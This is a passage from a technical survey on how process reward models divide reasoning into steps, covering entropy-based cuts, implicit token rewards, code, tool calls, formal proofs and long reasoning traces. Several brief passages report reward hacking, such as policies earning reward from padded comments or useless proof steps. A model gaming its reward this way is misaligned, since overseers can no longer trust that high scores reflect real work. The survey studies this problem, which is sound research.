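| OmegaPRM, retrained | 90.5% | 79.8% | 66.1% |
| EDU-PRM, random sampling | 71.0% | 76.4% | 69.7% |
| EDU-PRM, most probable token | 94.2% | 88.4% | 77.2% |

The standard EDU-PRM scores highest on all three sets, but the variant with random sampling does worse than Math-Shepherd on all three. Both versions cut at an entropy of 1.0, so the boundary rule can't explain the 12-point difference between them on MATH. A likely reason is that the standard version always writes the most probable token between boundaries, so any difference between two branches' answers must come from their choices at the boundaries. With random sampling, the difference could also arise between boundaries.

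The advantage also disappears in smaller PRMs. With 7 billion parameters, EDU-PRM judged 56.2% of the MATH solutions correctly, compared with 62.9% for Math-Shepherd, and recognised only 13% of the correct solutions. Half the solutions in each set are correct, so guessing would score 50%. But the small EDU-PRM beat the retrained Math-Shepherd in best-of-64 on MATH, 50.6% to 46.2%. None of these tests measures whether the PRM finds the first wrong step, which is where better boundaries should help most.

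*PRPO* splits solutions at entropy peaks for reinforcement learning and scores each piece with a PRM. Its script picks the k highest peaks that are at least m tokens apart. The minimum distance prevents tiny fragments. A fixed entropy threshold would give fewer boundaries if the policy model became more confident during training, and choosing a set number of peaks avoids this.

### Tests in policy training

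Most direct comparisons of probability-based cuts with other rules come from reinforcement learning without a PRM, so they test whether a rule helps train a policy model, not whether it makes a PRM more accurate.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, avoid fragments by counting uncertain tokens. A token is a cutpoint if its probability is below a threshold, and a step ends after a fixed number of cutpoints, five in their main experiment. This rule follows from squaring the number of cutpoints in each step and minimising the sum. For example, splitting ten cutpoints evenly between two steps gives 5² + 5² = 50, while splitting them into eight and two gives 8² + 2² = 68. Guo and colleagues want a step's value to change between one boundary and the next, which they measure with nine rollouts per boundary, but they don't require the step to be a complete thought.

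They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and compared their rule with splitting at line breaks and splitting into three equal pieces. Of the three methods, their rule with five cutpoints per step gave the highest accuracy, although it used fewer rollouts than the equal pieces. When they varied the number of cutpoints per step, two did slightly better than five, and 100 did much worse.

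Part of the method's advantage over GRPO comes from restricting which tokens receive the reward. Guo and colleagues apply each step's reward only to its cutpoints, leaving out tokens to which the policy model gave high probability. This restriction alone raised GRPO's accuracy from 45.7% to 53.6%, without dividing the output into steps. The full method reached 56.7%, so step-level rewards added 3.1 points when both methods used the restriction.

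Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO-VPS*, count high-entropy tokens in the same way, with about four per step. They reward each step for raising the policy model's probability of the correct answer. On MATH, the policy model learned faster, reached higher accuracy and produced shorter solutions with these steps than with solutions divided into six equal pieces. Steps with two high-entropy tokens did worse than steps with four in the same training time, because evaluating more boundaries slowed training. The comparison did not include cuts at line breaks or by meaning.

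Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning*, compare more rules. Their method, SAPO, trains a second network to predict the final reward at each boundary and uses the changes in its predictions to reward steps. They trained a model of 7 billion parameters on Geo3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, and changed only the rule for cutting:

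| Rule | Geo3K | LogicVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line breaks | 41.60% | 46.09% | 42.13% |
| Prompted steps ("Step 1") | 41.60% | 48.10% | 42.77% |
| Fixed number of low-probability tokens | 44.43% | 44.97% | 41.62% |
| High-entropy tokens | 52.75% | 47.30% | 45.81% |

Cutting at high-entropy tokens leads by more than eight points on Geo3K and by three on MathVerse, while prompted steps lead on LogicVista by about four problems. On four broader question sets, the averages range only from 71.30% to 72.36%, with entropy-based cutting again highest.

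The large gain on Geo3K should be interpreted with some caution. Gao and colleagues cut at the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, and the accuracy curve supporting this setting comes from the Geo3K test problems. They kept the same setting for the other test sets, where the gain is much smaller.

The paper calls the resulting pieces coherent reasoning steps, which also seems wrong. If 30% of tokens are boundaries, the average step is just over three tokens long, so "96 − 15 = 91" would probably contain several steps. The other rules produce much longer steps, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of where the boundaries are from the effect of how many there are. A fairer test would give every rule the same number of boundaries per solution.

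The settings of these methods show how little they agree on the size of a step:

| Method | Signal | Rule | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveStep | Probability | Every token in the lowest 2% | About 40 tokens |
| EDU-PRM | Entropy | Every token above 1.0 | Varies with the solution |
| Segment Policy Optimization | Probability | After five tokens below a threshold | Varies with the solution |
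| GRPO-VPS | Entropy | After about four tokens in the top 5% | About 80 tokens |
| SAPO | Entropy | Every token in the top 30% | About 3 tokens |

### Decisions and choices of wording

All these rules rely on uncertain tokens marking points where the reasoning could take another direction, but the model may only be uncertain about how to word the same step. Suppose that after line 2 of the pens solution, the policy model could continue with "So", "Now", "Then", "Next" or "Remove", each with a probability of 0.2, and that all five lead to the same subtraction. The entropy is 1.61. After "96 − 15 =", it could write "81" with a probability of 0.6 or "91" with 0.4, and the entropy is only 0.67. A threshold of 1.0 would put a boundary at the opening word but not at the result of the subtraction, even though only the result affects the answer.

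Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate these two kinds of uncertainty exactly. They divide the vocabulary into scaffold tokens, which are connectives and formatting, and content tokens, which are all the others. If s is the total probability of the scaffold tokens, then

H = H_b(s) + s·H_S + (1 − s)·H_C.

The first term is the uncertainty about whether a scaffold token comes next, H_S is the uncertainty about which one, and H_C is the uncertainty about the content. In the first pens example, s is 0.8 and the terms are 0.50, 1.11 and 0. In the second, s is 0 and all the entropy comes from content. Ranking the two positions by H_C instead of H would reverse their order.

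This matters most for models that write long mathematical solutions. Papamichalis and Ruane took the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and measured what share ranked that high mainly because of scaffolding. The share was 26 to 41% for models trained on mathematics or on the output of reasoning models, but no more than 3% for the older GPT-2 and Pythia models.

Other studies disagree about what high entropy means. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) calls high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because they often lead to different lines of reasoning, and lists "wait", "however" and "thus" among them. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats every position above an entropy threshold as a decision point. But *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens plan the solution, although most planning tokens do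 have high entropy. A rule that cuts at high entropy would then catch most planning tokens, but most of its cuts would fall on other tokens. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus on whether high entropy marks forks in the reasoning or just a model's lack of knowledge.

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* also lists parts of mathematical expressions among the low-entropy tokens. This can be consistent with the AdaptiveStep figures, despite the apparent contradiction. Even in the Mistral solutions, only about 11% of formula tokens fall below the threshold, so most of a formula can be predictable even if a few of its tokens are not.

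One remedy is to filter the tokens by type. *ARES* (2025), a method for training models that reason about images, counts a high-entropy token only if it is on a fixed list of words such as "but", "however" and "therefore". This removes names and digits, which would include the "91" in the pens solution, so the filter is better for finding changes of direction than for finding arithmetic mistakes.

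Removing the connectives instead would be risky too, because the choice of connective can affect what follows. For example, the model may check the subtraction after "Wait" but go straight to the price after "So". In a model trained on the output of a reasoning model, Papamichalis and Ruane found clear statistical dependence between the connective and the first content token after it.

A more direct test is to change the token and compare the continuations. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's", which can compete for the same position even though the choice doesn't affect the reasoning. Its method uses entropy only to find candidate positions, then substitutes other tokens at each one and samples continuations. Applied to PRMs, this would identify decisions by their effect on the value, which is what matters for rollout labels. But it requires rollouts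 for several alternatives at every candidate position, so using the probabilities would no longer save much computation.

A boundary where the policy model is only choosing between wordings does limited harm to a PRM. It requires eight more rollouts and adds another chance of a false 0 on a hard problem. Mistakes that the model makes with high probability are more serious. If it wrongly writes "91" with a probability of 0.99, cutting by probability or entropy places no boundary there, and the mistake shares a label with the text that follows, up to the next uncertain token.

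### Implicit rewards for every token

Another approach avoids choosing boundaries during training. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train an ORM in a form that also gives a reward for every token. They start with two copies of a language model, keep one fixed as the reference and train the other. The reward for a solution y is

r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)],

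where π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives the whole solution, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, and β is a positive constant. Training needs only solutions with correct and incorrect final answers. It raises r(y) for the correct ones and lowers it for the others.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the reward splits into one term per token:

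rᵢ = β log [π(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁) / π_ref(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁)].

If the reference model gives "91" a probability of 0.05 and the trained model gives it 0.01, the token's reward is β log 0.2. Yuan and colleagues use a β of 0.05, which makes this reward −0.08. The reward for a step is the sum of its tokens' rewards.

They also prove that the running total up to token t, written qₜ, is a kind of value:

qₜ = β log E[e^(r(y)/β)],

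where the average E runs over all the ways the reference model could complete the prefix. To see why, write e^(r(y)/β) as π(y)/π_ref(y) and split both probabilities into a part for the prefix and a part for the completion. Averaging the ratio for the completion over the reference model's completions gives 1, which leaves only the ratio for the prefix. This total lies between the average and the highest reward of the possible completions, much like the label in the entropy-regularized PRM.

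The result holds for any two language models, including untrained ones, provided the reference model can produce every text the other can, so it doesn't guarantee that the rewards track correctness. Whether they do depends on how well the trained model's r(y) separates right solutions from wrong ones.

Because the rewards of the steps add up to the rewards of the tokens, the total is the same for every division of the solution. The lowest step reward is not. The following rewards for the pens solution are invented, with "96 − 15 =" earning 0.3 and the rest of line 4 earning −1.2:

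| Cut | Step rewards | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five lines | 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, −0.9, −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Five lines and a cut before "91" | 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3, −1.2, −0.2 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| Three ideas | 0.5, −0.8, −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| One whole | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Yuan and colleagues use the lowest step reward to choose among solutions, so their choice can depend on the cuts even though their training doesn't. Suppose another solution has five lines with a reward of −0.12 each, for a total of −0.6. If each solution counts as one step, the pens solution is chosen. If both are cut into lines, the other solution is chosen, because its lowest reward is −0.12 and the pens solution's is −0.9.

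Yuan and colleagues also tried leaving out the reference model when scoring, and accuracy fell little or not at all. But omitting it makes the lowest reward depend more directly on step length. Each token's reward is then β times the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so merging two steps cannot raise the lowest reward. They justify the omission by treating the reference model as giving all tokens the same probability, so that its contribution cancels, but it would cancel only between steps with the same number of tokens.

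In best-of-N tests on MATH-500 with three policy models, the best version of the implicit PRM averaged 50.4%, compared with 47.8% for a Math-Shepherd PRM trained on the same data. Math-Shepherd took 38.8 times as much computation for data collection and training as another implicit version, which averaged 48.4%. Training the best version further on Math-Shepherd's step labels didn't help, as it then averaged 50.1%. Yuan and colleagues warn that noisy labels or their choice of training method could explain this, so the result doesn't show that step labels are useless.

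PRIME, a 2025 method by Cui and colleagues, uses implicit rewards in reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues describe it as training the PRM on outcome rewards at the same time as the policy model. Each token can receive its own reward, so the method needs no step boundaries. In the *GRPO-VPS* experiments, a released PRIME model averaged 50.1%, against 52.3% for the paper's own 7-billion-parameter model. PRIME scored higher on three of the four test sets but lower on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with 15.0% against 31.7%. Because the lower average came from one small set and the two models had different training data, the comparison is weak evidence for or against rewarding tokens directly.

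## Steps in code, tool use and formal proofs

Programs, tool calls and formal proofs have built-in step boundaries. A programming language's grammar determines where a statement or function ends, an agent must stop writing when it calls a tool, and a proof checker processes a proof one command at a time. These boundaries depend much less on how a policy model formats its output than line breaks in prose do. They still don't determine which unit to score, such as a statement or a whole function, or whether a well-formed step is a good one.

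### Units of a program

The pens problem can be written as a short Python function:

```python
def takings(boxes, per_box, given, price):
    # count the pens, remove the gifts, price the rest
    pens = boxes * per_box
    left = pens + given
    return left * price
```

The fourth line is wrong because it adds the gifts instead of subtracting them. Splitting the function by line gives five steps, with the first error at step 4, while treating the whole function as one step puts the error at step 1 of 1. The comment is a plan for the three lines below it, so it could also be a step of its own. Longer programs contain blocks, such as the body of a loop, which can be nested. Splitting by line separates the first line of a loop from the body that gives it a purpose.

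An unfinished program is hard to test, whatever unit counts as a step. A prefix that ends with "for box in boxes:" causes a syntax error. The first three lines above run, but the function returns nothing and fails every test, even though it contains no mistake yet. To label a prefix, a script therefore has a model complete the program and then runs the result on unit tests, which compare its output with known correct output. This is the rollout method with tests in place of an answer key. Tests are usually stricter, because a wrong solution to a mathematics problem can still reach the right number, while a wrong program rarely passes a whole set of tests.

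### Labelling lines of code

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, trained an early PRM for code that scores every line. They located the first bad line with a binary search like OmegaPRM's. At each line the search tests, the policy model completes the program from that point up to 20 times, and the search accepts the prefix if any completed program passes all the unit tests. The last line of the shortest rejected prefix and all the lines after it get the label −1, and the earlier lines get +1.

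In their five-line example, a completion of lines 1 to 3 passes the tests, so the script next tries lines 1 to 4. No completion of those four lines passes, so lines 1 to 3 get +1 and lines 4 and 5 get −1.

The pens function would ideally get the same labels, but a completer can easily repair the error in its fourth line by adding "left = pens - given" on the next line. Dai and colleagues describe a rejected prefix as one with unrecoverable errors, yet in Python a later line can overwrite almost any variable or function. The label depends on whether the policy model makes such a repair at least once in 20 attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of doing so, the wrong line has a 64% chance of getting +1.

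Comments get a label of 0. Without this rule, the policy model could collect reward by writing more comments, which are easier to produce than correct code.

The line scores helped somewhat in reinforcement learning. With unit tests as the only reward, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 27.5% of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition programming problems. Adding the line scores raised this to 28.5%, and also using the PRM to initialize the network that estimates values during training raised it to 30.1%. The gains came from responses longer than 100 tokens.

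The choice of training data mattered about as much. With a second policy model, a PRM trained on all the labelled programs gave 26.9%, below the 28.2% without a PRM. Training only on programs that failed but had a prefix the policy model could complete correctly gave 29.8%. This makes sense because the labels in those programs change partway through. When every line has the same label, the labels add little to the test result for the whole program.

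*RM -RF* (2026) describes another line-level PRM, whose labels come from compiling altered versions of the code. Dai and colleagues did not compare lines with any other unit, so their results are better evidence for dense rewards in code than for using lines as steps.

### Whole drafts against lines

*Reasoning Through Execution* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that outcome signals work better than line-level ones. Its method, first released in December 2024, needs no trained PRM. In each round, the policy model reasons about a strategy, writes a complete program and receives its test results. The same model then criticises and scores the draft. A beam search keeps the three best drafts and continues for up to five rounds.

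Yu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on LBPP, a set of 162 difficult programming problems. The model solved 59.9% of them with scores for whole drafts and 38.3% with scores for individual lines. In a second comparison, apparently with trained reward models, the figures were 37.0% and 32.1%. They attribute the difference to the limited information in an incomplete line of thought.

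The comparison used the same policy model and problems throughout, but it changed more than the size of the step. The "lines" were lines of reasoning text, not code, so the comparison did not test Dai and colleagues' approach. More importantly, the whole-draft version ran the program and used the results. When Yu and colleagues removed execution from their own method, it solved only 43.8% of the problems. Execution could therefore account for about 16 of the 22 points between drafts and lines. The remaining 6 points or so amount to nine problems.

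They also trained two line-level PRMs and gave every method the same number of model calls. One PRM learned from 13,644 labels by GPT-4o and the other from 836 steps checked by three of the researchers. With 100 calls, the PRMs solved 35.8% and 42.0% of the problems, compared with 64.2% for the draft method. With 20 calls, the better PRM was four percentage points behind the draft method. Both training sets are much smaller than PRM800K, which has 800,000 labels, and the researchers who checked the steps agreed only moderately (Cohen's κ of 0.44).

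Calling the winning signal an outcome reward is also a little misleading. The search scores each draft, and the score determines what it writes next, so by Sullivan and Koller's definition the signal is a PRM whose steps are whole drafts. On that reading, steps that a computer can run did better in the experiment than steps that it can't.

### Functions as steps

Treating each function as a step is a compromise between scoring every line and scoring only the whole program. Zhang, Qin and colleagues proposed this for PRMs in *DreamPRM-Code* (2025) and developed it further in *FunPRM* (2026). They object that splitting a program by line can produce hundreds of steps, which take a lot of compute to score.

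They prompt the policy model to put the main function first and the helper functions after it, without nesting any function inside another. Each function opens with a docstring, a short description of its purpose. In one example, a program that finds the median of two sorted arrays has three steps, one per function. The main function sets out a binary search, the next finds the numbers on either side of a possible split, and the last checks whether the split is correct.

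The first of these steps can't run by itself because the main function calls helpers that don't exist yet. It can still be a good or bad start because it commits the program to an algorithm, so with this ordering the first score largely reflects the quality of the plan.

The labels come from rollouts at the end of each function, but *FunPRM* then adjusts them. It adds a correction to each label for an unfinished program, trains the PRM for one update on the corrected labels, and tests the PRM on complete programs, whose test results are reliable. It then changes the corrections in the direction that would have made the PRM more accurate on those complete programs.

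The papers compare functions with lines only indirectly. *FunPRM* includes Skywork-PRM, an existing model that it describes as scoring each line of code. The table shows the percentage of 454 LiveCodeBench problems solved when each reward model chose among eight programs:

| Policy model | ORM | Skywork-PRM | FunPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 35.44 | 33.92 | 36.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.40 | 29.30 | 29.74 |
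| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 18.67 | 19.40 | 21.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 18.03 | 18.72 | 19.60 |

FunPRM scores highest in every row, 0.4 to 2.4 points above Skywork-PRM. But Skywork-PRM was trained separately, on different data and without label correction, so the lead can't be attributed to using functions as steps.

An ablation in *FunPRM* compares splitting programs into functions with leaving them whole. With o4-mini as the policy model, the full method solved 80.9% of 131 recent problems. Removing the prompt that asks for functions turns the PRM into an ORM, and this version solved 80.1%, or one problem fewer. The prompt also changes the programs that the policy model writes, so even a larger difference could come from better programs rather than better scores. Some hard problems also have single-function solutions, which give the PRM only one step to score.

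*DreamPRM-Code* has no line-level baseline. It reports the same 80.9% on the 131 problems with a smaller PRM choosing among four programs instead of eight. An ORM scores 79.4% on those problems.

### Decisions in comments

Liu and colleagues also applied AdaptiveStep to code. The method cuts a solution at tokens that the policy model gave a low probability. Their policy model was a DeepSeek model they had fine-tuned on problems from the programming site LeetCode. The solutions averaged 14.4 lines, but AdaptiveStep divided them into an average of only 5.69 steps. With eight rollouts per step, that means running about 46 programs per solution, compared with about 115 if each line were a step.

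About 80% of the uncertain tokens were in comments, but comments also hold 73.85% of all tokens, according to the detailed count in Liu and colleagues' appendix. By that count, a token in a comment is at most about 1.4 times as likely to be uncertain as a token in code. Liu and colleagues also write that comments hold only 19% of all tokens, but this seems to be the share of lines, which is 19.98% in the appendix.

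Per line, however, comments average about 0.59 uncertain tokens and code about 0.04, mainly because the comments are much longer. A rule that splits at every line would therefore put most of its boundaries where this policy model had low uncertainty about what to write.

Liu and colleagues also found that 91% of the comments with uncertain tokens plan the lines that follow, while 9% explain the lines before. Within the code itself, Boolean operators such as "and" make up 0.26% of all tokens but 3.21% of uncertain ones, a ratio of about twelve. Part of this difference arises because spaces, which are rarely uncertain, account for 78% of the tokens counted. Excluding them lowers the ratio to about three.

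These figures suggest that a PRM for code should score plans as well as lines of code. If a comment announces a greedy algorithm for a problem that needs another method, every line below it can correctly implement the wrong algorithm. As with the lead-ins in the pens solution, a boundary after the comment would let a search drop the plan early. Dai and colleagues ruled this out by labelling all comments 0, though they had a good reason. One compromise could be to score a comment by how much it changes the chance of passing the tests, which would reward useful plans but not padding.

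Other methods deliberately have the policy model plan before it writes code. *FunPRM* describes CodePRM, a 2025 method in which the model first writes a plan in ordinary language, and the parts of the plan are treated as steps. Yu and colleagues found that removing the reasoning before each draft lowered their result from 59.9% to 55.6%, so the plan seems to affect the program. But this doesn't show that the policy model is making a real decision when it is uncertain about a word in a comment. As in mathematics, it may only be choosing between two ways of wording the same plan.

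The accuracy results don't settle the matter either. In guided decoding, where the PRM picks the next token whenever the policy model is unsure, accuracy rose from 26.28% to 28.00% on 175 LeetCode problems, a gain of three problems. On LiveCodeBench it rose from 19.21% to 19.92%. The AdaptiveStep PRM that Liu and colleagues trained only on mathematics also reached 28.00% on LeetCode, so the boundaries in the code data can't have been essential to that gain. The code PRM was better than an ORM trained on the same data at choosing among finished programs, but Liu and colleagues did not train a PRM on steps cut at lines.

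### Tool calls and screen actions

An agent is a language model that takes actions such as searching the web, running code or clicking on a screen. After each action, it receives an observation, such as a page of search results. The end of an action is a natural step boundary, because the policy model generates the text up to that point and the observation that follows comes from elsewhere.

Step boundaries in tool use are easy to find, but labelling the steps is hard. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut and has to be estimated from the eventual outcome. For example, a search can be well formed but return nothing useful. *CodeTool* (2025) addresses this by giving each step one score for whether the code for the tool call is correct and runs, and another for whether the call helps to finish the task, with a penalty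 for redundant calls.

A tool call may also be too large a unit. Suppose an agent looking for a Friday train picks the right timetable tool but enters Thursday's date. A single score for the call covers both the correct choice of tool and the wrong date.

*GEAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and tests boundaries based on the policy model's behaviour instead. It keeps the outcome reward of GRPO, without training a PRM, and changes how much of that reward each token receives. Its script computes the probability of every token twice, once as usual and once after giving the same model the correct answer. A much lower second probability marks a point where the policy model has departed from what it would write if given the answer. A segment begins there and ends at the first token whose entropy is more than 1.5 times the entropy at the start. All tokens in the segment share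 the weight of its first token. Tokens in segments that begin with a large departure get less credit in a successful attempt and more blame in a failed one.

They compared several ways of cutting on mathematics problems that the policy model could solve with the help of a Python tool:

| Boundaries | Their own test set | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 67.6% | 83.6% |
| Every token separately | 68.3% | 84.4% |
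| Tool calls | 68.2% | 84.0% |
| Adaptive | 73.9% | 87.9% |

Tool-call boundaries gave almost no gain over ordinary GRPO, while adaptive boundaries added 6.3 and 4.3 points. The comparison favors adaptive boundaries, however, because in both versions the first token sets the weight for the whole segment. An adaptive segment starts at a large departure by design, so its first token carries a strong signal, whereas the first token after a tool call may not. Weighting each segment by its average or largest departure would better test where the boundaries should go.

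The adaptive result is also sensitive to its settings. Raising the threshold for starting a segment from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered accuracy on the first test set from 73.9% to 69.3%. The full method did well on tool-use benchmarks, but this comparison of boundaries covers only mathematics, where tool calls play a supporting role.

For agents that operate a computer, the usual step is one screen action, such as a click. The raw text of the action, "click 128, 453", can't be interpreted without the screen. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses one model to identify the element at those coordinates and another to describe how the screen changed. A third model reads the timeline of these descriptions, requests details of particular screenshots if needed, and puts each action into one of nine classes. It gets the whole attempt before it judges any action, whereas an ordinary PRM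 gets only the actions up to the one it is scoring. This makes it easier to identify a click that caused a problem ten actions later, but a judge that needs the finished attempt can't guide a search while the attempt is still running.

To test it, they collected human labels for 5,634 actions in 278 tasks. About 500 of the actions were errors. Their 9-billion-parameter judge found 33.1% of the errors, and 44.5% of the actions it flagged were errors, for an F1 score of 38.0. Its F1 score was 74.2 when judging whether the whole attempt succeeded. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because errors are rare among actions, but finding a third of the errors is a poor result for a type of step with such clear boundaries.

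Even so, the action scores may have helped in training. Wan and colleagues trained an agent to edit presentations and rewarded it with the judge's score for the whole attempt. Adding the average action score to the reward raised success on new tasks from 33.62% to 38.84%. The gain is promising but uncertain, because repeated runs varied by about two points and training with only a yes-or-no verdict from the same judge reached 35.94%.

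### Steps that a proof checker accepts

A formal proof is written in an unambiguous language, and each command in it is a step. A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of a logic. If the pens solution were a formal proof, the checker would reject "96 − 15 = 91". It can also check an unfinished proof and list what remains to be proved, so a validity label needs neither rollouts nor human judgement.

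Steps in a formal proof are better defined than any other kind because a checker guarantees that each one is complete and valid, but their size isn't fixed. Someone could prove that (12 × 8 − 15) × 2 = 162 in three commands, one for each calculation, or in one command that does all the arithmetic automatically. The checker accepts both, so whoever writes the proof still decides how much goes into each step.

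*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) introduces FoVER, a method that uses formal verification tools to label PRM training data. Language models write solutions to formal logic and theorem-proving tasks, and then the solver Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle label the steps. PRMs trained on the resulting dataset, FoVER-40K, did better on average than baseline PRMs on informal reasoning benchmarks. Training on exactly labeled formal steps can therefore help a PRM judge informal steps, whose boundaries are much less clear.

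A valid step may not be useful, though. For example, an attempt to prove that some negative number has a square of 9 can begin by proposing 3. The checker accepts this step, but the proof then requires showing that 3 is negative, which is impossible. Another proof might swap the two sides of an equation and then swap them back. None of these steps brings the proof closer to completion. A PRM trained only on validity labels would not learn to score such steps lower, and a policy model trained on its scores could fill its proofs with them, much as the policy model of Setlur and colleagues ended up rephrasing the question.

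As with steps in prose, the remedy is to measure how the chance of finishing the proof changes from one step to the next. Estimating that chance again requires rollouts, so the result depends on the model that generates them, but the proof checker can establish with certainty whether each rollout succeeded.

Weaker automatic checks miss more errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* checks each basic operation of a program against its declared type, meaning the kinds of input and output it allows, so no one has to label any steps. But "pens + given" and "pens - given" both take two whole numbers and produce another, so a type check would accept both the faulty line of the pens function and the correct one.

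Why labels from formal proofs should help with informal reasoning at all is a question that *VeriBound* (2026) takes up mathematically. One of its results limits the error in choosing among K solutions to

K × ε × (1 − p)^(K−1),

where ε is the PRM's error rate on single steps and p is the policy model's chance of solving the problem. With eight solutions, an error rate of 0.1 and a 30% chance of success, the limit is about 0.07. The formula has no term for the number of steps in a solution, although every extra step gives the PRM another chance to make a mistake.

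## Long reasoning traces with checks and retractions

Models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 learned through reinforcement learning to write thousands of tokens before they answer. In these reasoning traces, they try an approach, express doubt about it, check it and sometimes abandon it. They may write a wrong line in ordinary language, build on it and retract it much later, whereas a proof checker would reject the line at once.

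Long reasoning traces cause two problems for the methods described so far. Stopping the labels at the first wrong step loses little if every later step inherits the mistake, but in these traces later steps can be right again. The traces also contain far more steps. Xiong and colleagues found that splitting them at blank lines gives more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens each. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) counted every non-empty line as a step in traces on AIME problems, and the median trace had 330 steps for the 2024 competition and 405 for 2025.

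Labeling steps this small takes a lot of compute. With eight rollouts per boundary, a trace of 150 steps of 30 tokens would need about 2.7 million tokens of rollouts. Small steps also split single thoughts. In one trace from *The Shape of Overthinking*, the model writes that an equation has no solution, then that this contradicts a known lemma, then that the error may lie in its initial steps, and then that an algebraic expansion must be wrong. The four lines count as four separate backtracking steps, but they express one doubt. A reasoning beat is a larger unit, a stretch of the trace with one purpose, such as trying an approach, checking it or abandoning it.

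### DeepSeek's objection to step rewards

The best-known case against PRMs comes from Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025), who in *DeepSeek-R1* trained their model to reason using rewards from fixed rules instead of a learned reward model. They had tried PRMs early on and given up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research projects developed, recounts their reasons. They found it difficult to define a small step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. Their other reasons were that a process reward from a model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the policy model finds ways to score well without reasoning better, and that such a reward model needs retraining.

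The finished model solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems, so strong reasoning evidently doesn't require step rewards. This result doesn't show how much a good PRM would have added. The objection about defining steps concerns fine-grained steps in general reasoning, so it applies less to mathematics, where steps are easier to define than in most domains.

The first two reasons are closely linked, since judging a step requires knowing which claim it makes. Some later researchers kept step rewards but dropped the trained PRM, while others kept the PRM and changed its steps and labels. Both groups have to decide how to treat a mistake that the reasoning model itself corrects.

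### A wrong sum and its correction

Suppose a reasoning model works on the pens problem and writes:

1. 12 × 8 = 96.
2. 96 − 15 = 91.
3. Wait, 91 + 15 is 106, not 96.
4. So 96 − 15 = 81.
5. 81 × 2 = 162, so the answer is $162.

The table uses invented values. They describe a hypothetical model that solves the problem 90% of the time from scratch and often catches its own mistakes.

| Line | Labels up to the first error | Labels that credit the correction | Value after the line | Change in value |
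|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | −0.25 |
| 3 | none | 1 | 0.95 | +0.25 |
| 4 | none | 1 | 0.98 | +0.03 |
| 5 | none | 1 | 1.00 | +0.02 |

Labels that end at the first error give a PRM no training signal that line 3 was a good step. *AutoPRM*'s rule would mark lines 3 to 5 as incorrect, including the right answer. Math-Shepherd's any-success rule is too lenient. At a value of 0.70, at least one of eight rollouts almost always succeeds, so the wrong sum gets a 1.

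It makes sense for line 2 to keep its penalty even after the model retracts it. During a search, the PRM has to score line 2 before line 3 exists. In reinforcement learning the whole trace is available, but a trace that goes straight to 81 is still shorter and safer. The rule that combines the scores should account for the retraction when determining how much the error counts against the finished solution. Scoring steps by their change in value already handles this well, because the loss at line 2 and the gain at line 3 cancel, so the policy model gains nothing by making a mistake in order to fix it.

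It is harder to decide whether the error and its correction belong to one beat. Line 2 attempts a calculation and line 3 checks it, which suggests two beats. But lines 2 to 4 share a purpose, finding the number of pens left. If they form one step, that step ends with a correct result and raises the value by 0.03, and no label marks the mistake. This may be acceptable for choosing among finished solutions, but it is worse for search, which can no longer drop the wrong calculation early, and for teaching the policy model to subtract.

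Merging an error with its correction also works only when the correction comes soon after. In the trace about the equation, the doubt was about the initial steps. Since a step has to be consecutive text, a step that held both the mistake and the doubt would include everything in between. Keeping an error and its correction in separate steps therefore seems the better default.

Some retractions involve no error. The model might start with the price of a box, see that this doesn't help and go back, without writing anything false. A correctness label would not penalise these steps, and the change in value over the whole detour is about zero. Abandoned steps therefore need a different label from wrong ones.

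### Labels after the first error

*Beyond the First Error* builds a PRM around corrected mistakes. It first shows that existing PRMs handle them badly. The researchers collected two sets of solutions with correct final answers. One set contained no errors, and the other contained errors that the model had corrected. They then measured how often three PRMs judged the solutions correct:

| PRM | No errors | Corrected errors |
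|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 79% | 27% |

Part of this drop may come from the rule for rejecting solutions. If one low score is enough to reject a solution, a PRM that correctly gives the wrong step a low score will fail the test.

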